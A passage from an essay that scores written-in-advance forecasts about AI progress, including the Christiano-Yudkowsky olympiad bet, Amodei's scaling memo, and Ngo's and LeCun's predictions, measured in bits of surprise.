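The human brain is only one case, but it proves that a system can learn to do science after encountering only a few hundred million words. Byrnes is therefore right that a much more efficient way of learning exists, though today's AI systems may reach the same abilities without it.

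## How forecasts made in advance have turned out

Forecasts written down before the results came in avoid the weakness Ngo admitted in his own argument. To score a forecast, we need to know when the person made it, exactly what they predicted and what happened. Many well-known forecasts about AI are worded too vaguely to score.

### Before GPT-3

In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get faster computers. He estimated that matching the human brain would take about 100 trillion instructions a second, and expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. He was about right on hardware, since the best graphics cards for home computers now do roughly that many calculations a second. But his estimate was for running a mind, and training one takes far more computation. A machine of that speed would need about 95 years to train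 GPT-3. Moravec also didn't say what kind of program would use the hardware, so his success is only weak evidence about whether memorising patterns leads to reasoning.

Yudkowsky distrusted estimates of this kind. In a 2021 conversation with Ngo, he pointed out that we know how brains and computers each use energy, and can see that we could infer almost nothing about one's energy use from the other's. He expected the same to be true of computation.

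The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about how fast AI would improve once it became capable. Hanson expected many groups to contribute improvements and share them, so no single project would get far ahead. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design might get far ahead. Neither forecast the main development of the next decade, in which fairly simple networks became much better as researchers trained them on far more computers.

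In an earlier 2021 exchange with Ngo about what had gone wrong, Yudkowsky said he had looked for the most powerful argument against Hanson's objections. He had therefore missed that they could fail "in a more boring way", when someone used 10,000 of Google's AI chips and made progress. He partly blamed the audience, who had nodded along to Hanson, because he had concentrated on persuading them instead of asking how his own beliefs might be wrong. He also said he had only ever claimed that self-improvement would take AI far beyond human level, not that AI would need it to get there. If so, his main claim of 2008 is still untested.

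Hanson and Yudkowsky were both partly wrong. Yudkowsky counts the speed of progress against Hanson, but the leading AI companies have stayed fairly close to one another, as Hanson expected. When Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would do before it became fully general, he said none came to mind. He thought his model of the future should let him predict such things only rarely. That leaves few predictions to check from the years when deep learning took off.

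Amodei has a better claim to have foreseen it. In his 2026 interview with Patel, he described his old memo "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in which he argued that clever techniques matter little compared with a few basic things. He recalled listing seven: computing power, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training goal that keeps working at any scale, and two points about keeping the network's numbers stable.

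Amodei dated the memo to 2017 but also said he wrote it when GPT-1 had just come out, which was in 2018 according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025). People outside OpenAI know the memo mainly from Amodei's recollections, so they can't check the date or the wording.

There is better evidence that Amodei held this view before GPT-3. After he joined the Chinese company Baidu in 2014, his team there published results showing that larger speech-recognition models worked better. He also co-wrote OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling, which came out a few months before GPT-3 and predicted that models would keep improving as they got larger. OpenAI then gave him 50% to 60% of its computing power to build GPT-3, which suggests that the company took the prediction seriously. Amodei says, though, that he was only about 50% confident when he first saw the scaling results in 2019.

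The memo's list is so broad that it would have fitted other outcomes too. It allowed for any training goal that scales, including reinforcement learning, and was not specific to language models. If language models had stalled and robots had learned everything by trial and error, Amodei could still have claimed to be right. Transformers and training in step-by-step reasoning have also contributed a lot, which counts against his claim that new methods matter little.

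### What Ngo and Yudkowsky expected in 2021

In a document dated 25 September 2021, Ngo forecast that AI would become superhuman at theorem-proving, programming and much office work and research before it became general. In a discussion that MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, published the same year, one participant disagreed and expected AI that was really good at programming or proving theorems to be "a hair's breadth away from full AGI".

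So far, events have followed the order Ngo predicted, since AI systems prove famous theorems but still fall short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its staff. But much of Ngo's list has yet to happen, and he gave no dates. "A hair's breadth" could also mean a year or two. If a fully general system arrives before AI has overtaken people at most office work, the forecast on MIRI's site will look more accurate than his.

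Ngo also imagined an AI that had learned only to answer questions and could do so as well as a person. He thought it would find a range of real-world tasks very hard without specific training, and that getting it to match people would be more like teaching chimpanzees science than teaching adults to reason about a new subject. Chatbots turned out to be much better at exams than at jobs, though agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index then rose quickly. The gap narrowed faster than his comparison with chimpanzees suggests, but this doesn't refute him, because companies train their agents for practical work.

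Yudkowsky was "pretty sure" that GPT-4 would not produce reasonable, correct science papers. His answer was still "largely 'nope'" for GPT-5, which he pictured as GPT-3's architecture with more layers and more training. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and did not write such papers, so the first forecast was right, though a safe one. GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and nobody could rely on it to write correct papers by itself. But OpenAI had trained it to reason at length, so it was not the system Yudkowsky had described, which makes the second forecast harder to score.

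Yudkowsky then asked whether people might produce such papers within five years by using shallow learning in any way. He did not rule this out, but if they did, he would suspect that the shallow learning had added up to something deep. The five years ended in autumn 2026, at about the time OpenAI released its 722 mathematics papers. These may not count, because he usually distinguished mathematics from science. Even if they do, his answer allowed for both success and failure.

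A January 2026 forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence gave AI a 20% chance of writing, from scratch and by the end of the year, a paper publishable in a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, AI seemed to have done this. Several people then objected that AI agents could find the proofs but couldn't explain them well enough to write the paper unaided. The forecaster decided that the result was ambiguous, though the prediction had been beaten "in spirit".

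### The olympiad bet

The clearest test from this period is a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, under the usual time limits. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. They staked credibility instead of money, and Christiano used these two figures to work out in advance how much credibility each result should be worth.

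If an AI reached gold, Yudkowsky would have given the result twice the probability that Christiano did. Taking the logarithm to base 2 turns this likelihood ratio into bits:

log₂(16/8) = 1 bit

If no AI reached gold, Christiano would have given that result 92% and Yudkowsky 84%:

log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13 bits

Someone who trusted the two men equally on such questions would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano if AI won a gold medal. If it didn't, they would trust Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky, a shift of about an eighth of a bit. Both men expected AI to fall short, so a failure would have been weak evidence about which of them to trust.

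In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced scores of 35 out of 42, the threshold for gold. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), the organisers certified Google's result, whereas OpenAI evaluated its own model without entering. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) adds that OpenAI had three former medallists grade each proof. Tao warned that such scores depend heavily on the conditions, such as whether a team gets extra time or hints, or submits only the best of several attempts. Google had given its model some general hints and a collection of good solutions to other problems. Yudkowsky won the bet in substance, though given these conditions one could dispute whether its strict terms were met.

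Others had also made forecasts about the olympiad. In 2022, 169 people took part in a tournament described in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events. The last column of this table measures how surprising the gold medal was for each forecaster, using the negative logarithm of the probability to base 2:

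| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Surprise when it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 bits |

The result suggests that not every success of deep learning counts against Yudkowsky. He doubted that stacking more layers would lead to general intelligence, but the gold medal surprised him less than it surprised Christiano, who expected gradual progress. However, Christiano believed that most people working in deep learning would have given an even higher probability than Yudkowsky did. If he was right, they deserve more credit than either man. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's olympiad work, was less optimistic. In 2021 he predicted that AI would score 30% by July 2025 on MATH, a much easier set of problems, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic.

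The bet was also about how fast AI would progress, not how smoothly. Google's system had scored 28 points in 2024, when it took more time than contestants get, so its improvement to 35 was not especially sharp.

### What the medal showed about reasoning

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals revealed little about what AI could do, because almost none of the contest's problems fell between what AI could already solve and what was far beyond it. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates olympiad problems for difficulty. He rated the five problems that the models solved between 5 and 25, and the one they failed at 50, which he calls "brutal". Google had already announced in May that a model had solved a problem rated 30 in another competition, and its specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024.

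This argument doesn't cancel the bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, which comes from comparing forecasts made in 2021, while Epoch AI was asking what the medals added for someone who already knew the systems of early 2025. But the argument does make the medals weak evidence of deep thought. Epoch AI found that most of the solved problems could be solved by carefully doing the obvious thing. On the first problem, a person needs one geometric insight, but the models lacked it and used paragraphs of algebra instead. Epoch AI was impressed by the models' reliability, since each model had only one submission per problem and its five proofs had no logical gaps.

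Christiano had worried that a gold medal could depend on a lucky set of easy problems. He gave AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem by 2025, and no system did so within the time limits. The blog Planned Obsolescence reports that several systems got perfect scores in July 2026. In January, its author had given AI an 80% chance of solving that year's hardest problem.

### Forecasts by sceptics and optimists

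nostalgebraist predicted in 2021 that larger language models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate the routine language tasks one could imagine doing with GPT-3, but would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. The models have certainly had an impact, but "banal" is the wrong word for systems that solve famous open problems. The post also said that language models might one day become parts of a general AI, so a defender could say that the forecast was only about making the networks larger.

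Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more testable forecast in January 2022. He said that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots could answer such questions. The forecast was clearly wrong, and it concerned the step in Ngo's argument where predicting text leads to a world-model. LeCun also thinks that human-level AI needs further breakthroughs, and Big Technology reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agrees. The large gains from new training methods give this view some support, but we can't score it without knowing what counts as a breakthrough.

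Marcus's forecasts have a mixed record. He wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", a year before GPT-4 came out. For 2025, he predicted that no system would solve more than four of a set of tasks from his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judged this correct. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Marcus called the olympiad results impressive but said it was much harder to know how much they mattered. After GPT-5's poor launch, *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* criticised Marcus's New York Times essay and argued that GPT-5 was on trend and a very large improvement on the original GPT-4. The results of 2026 support that argument.

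Optimistic forecasts have also been wrong. Taylor found that most of the forecasts about 2025 in a convenience sample had overestimated AI. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The proof of one such problem, the Riemann hypothesis, came almost a year after the deadline and used another company's model.

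In 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He and Taylor disagree more about what this forecast meant than about what happened. Taylor scored it as false "in the relevant sense", because the number of lines is a poor measure of how much work AI does. Amodei told Patel that it had come true at Anthropic and some other places, but called it a very weak criterion.

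### Ngo's forecasts for the end of 2025

Ngo, in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), proposed measuring AI by how long human experts would need to match it. A "one-hour AGI", for instance, would beat most experts who had an hour for each task, on most cognitive tasks. He then listed ten things that he thought were each more likely than not by the end of 2025, and some at which the best humans would still be better. This table covers the ones that bear most on reasoning and work:

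| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| AI designs, codes and distributes whole apps, but not the most complex ones | Right, at least for simple apps |
| AI beats any human at any computer task an office worker can do in ten minutes | Wrong as worded |
| AI makes coherent five-minute films | Probably wrong |
| AI writes award-winning stories and publishable books | Unclear, since he didn't say which awards or publishers |
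| AI does better than most peer reviewers | Unclear, with no agreed measure |
| Humans remain better at pursuing a plan over several days | Right |
| Humans remain better at scientific breakthroughs, including new theorems | Right, but out of date for theorems within a year |

Ngo's film forecast looks wrong because, as late as August 2026, Planned Obsolescence had found no good example of a coherent four-minute AI-made film from a one-paragraph prompt. Ngo didn't require a single prompt, so a film made with more human help might have met his wording. Overall, he was better at predicting what AI would still be unable to do than what it would achieve.

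In the comments, Ngo guessed that AI would take another six or seven years to stay coherent over several days. He assumed that the length of task it could handle would grow tenfold every year and a half. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, expected growth to speed up, partly because AI would learn to generalise from shorter tasks to longer ones and partly because it would help with AI research. He predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do everything on Ngo's list of remaining human strengths, with the possible exception of manual labour. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 favour Kokotajlo, but the rest of his forecast has another year to run. Both expected continuous progress through many intermediate lengths of task, but they disagreed about the pace.

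### How much the advance record adds

People tend to remember the forecasts that came true. If 200 people each make a forecast with a 5% chance of being right, about ten will be right, and they may seem to have had special insight. Amodei's memo became well known after his company had succeeded. Ngo pointed out a similar bias in his own post, since he had devised his framework two years earlier and would not have shared it if he had changed his mind. Even Branwen, who made the fullest case for scaling, admits in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that he was surprised GPT-3 kept improving with size.

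Selection can also have the opposite effect. Taylor notes that people who make striking short-term forecasts are more likely to expect impressive AI, which could explain why so many of the collected forecasts were too optimistic.

Surveys that ask everyone the same questions avoid much of this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts from the 2022 tournament with results on four AI benchmarks, including the olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. Progress on these benchmarks was much faster than both groups expected.

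The errors in later forecasts were less one-sided. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people that opened in November 2024. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o3 passed the median forecast for the end of 2025 within weeks. By spring 2025, AI was only about halfway to the median forecast on a test of how well it uses ordinary computer programs. *Planned Obsolescence* was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks in 2025, but estimated that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than forecast in 2026, with mathematics furthest ahead.

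These surveys are good evidence that people underestimated deep learning, especially in mathematics. They are weaker evidence for Ngo's account of why it works, because rapid progress could be smooth or abrupt. The tournament found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks, so the credit Yudkowsky earned for his olympiad forecast is a poor reason to trust his other claims about AI.

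Ngo's best advance evidence is his forecast about the order of achievements. Suppose, for illustration, that events so far had a probability of 0.8 on the continuity view and 0.4 on Yudkowsky's. They would then double the odds in Ngo's favour, which would offset the smallest plausible discount for his post-hoc reasoning but not a fivefold one. The figure of 0.4 may be too low, since Yudkowsky had no objection to a machine proving the Riemann hypothesis first. If it should be 0.6, the odds would rise by a factor of about 1.3, which would offset only a small part of the discount.
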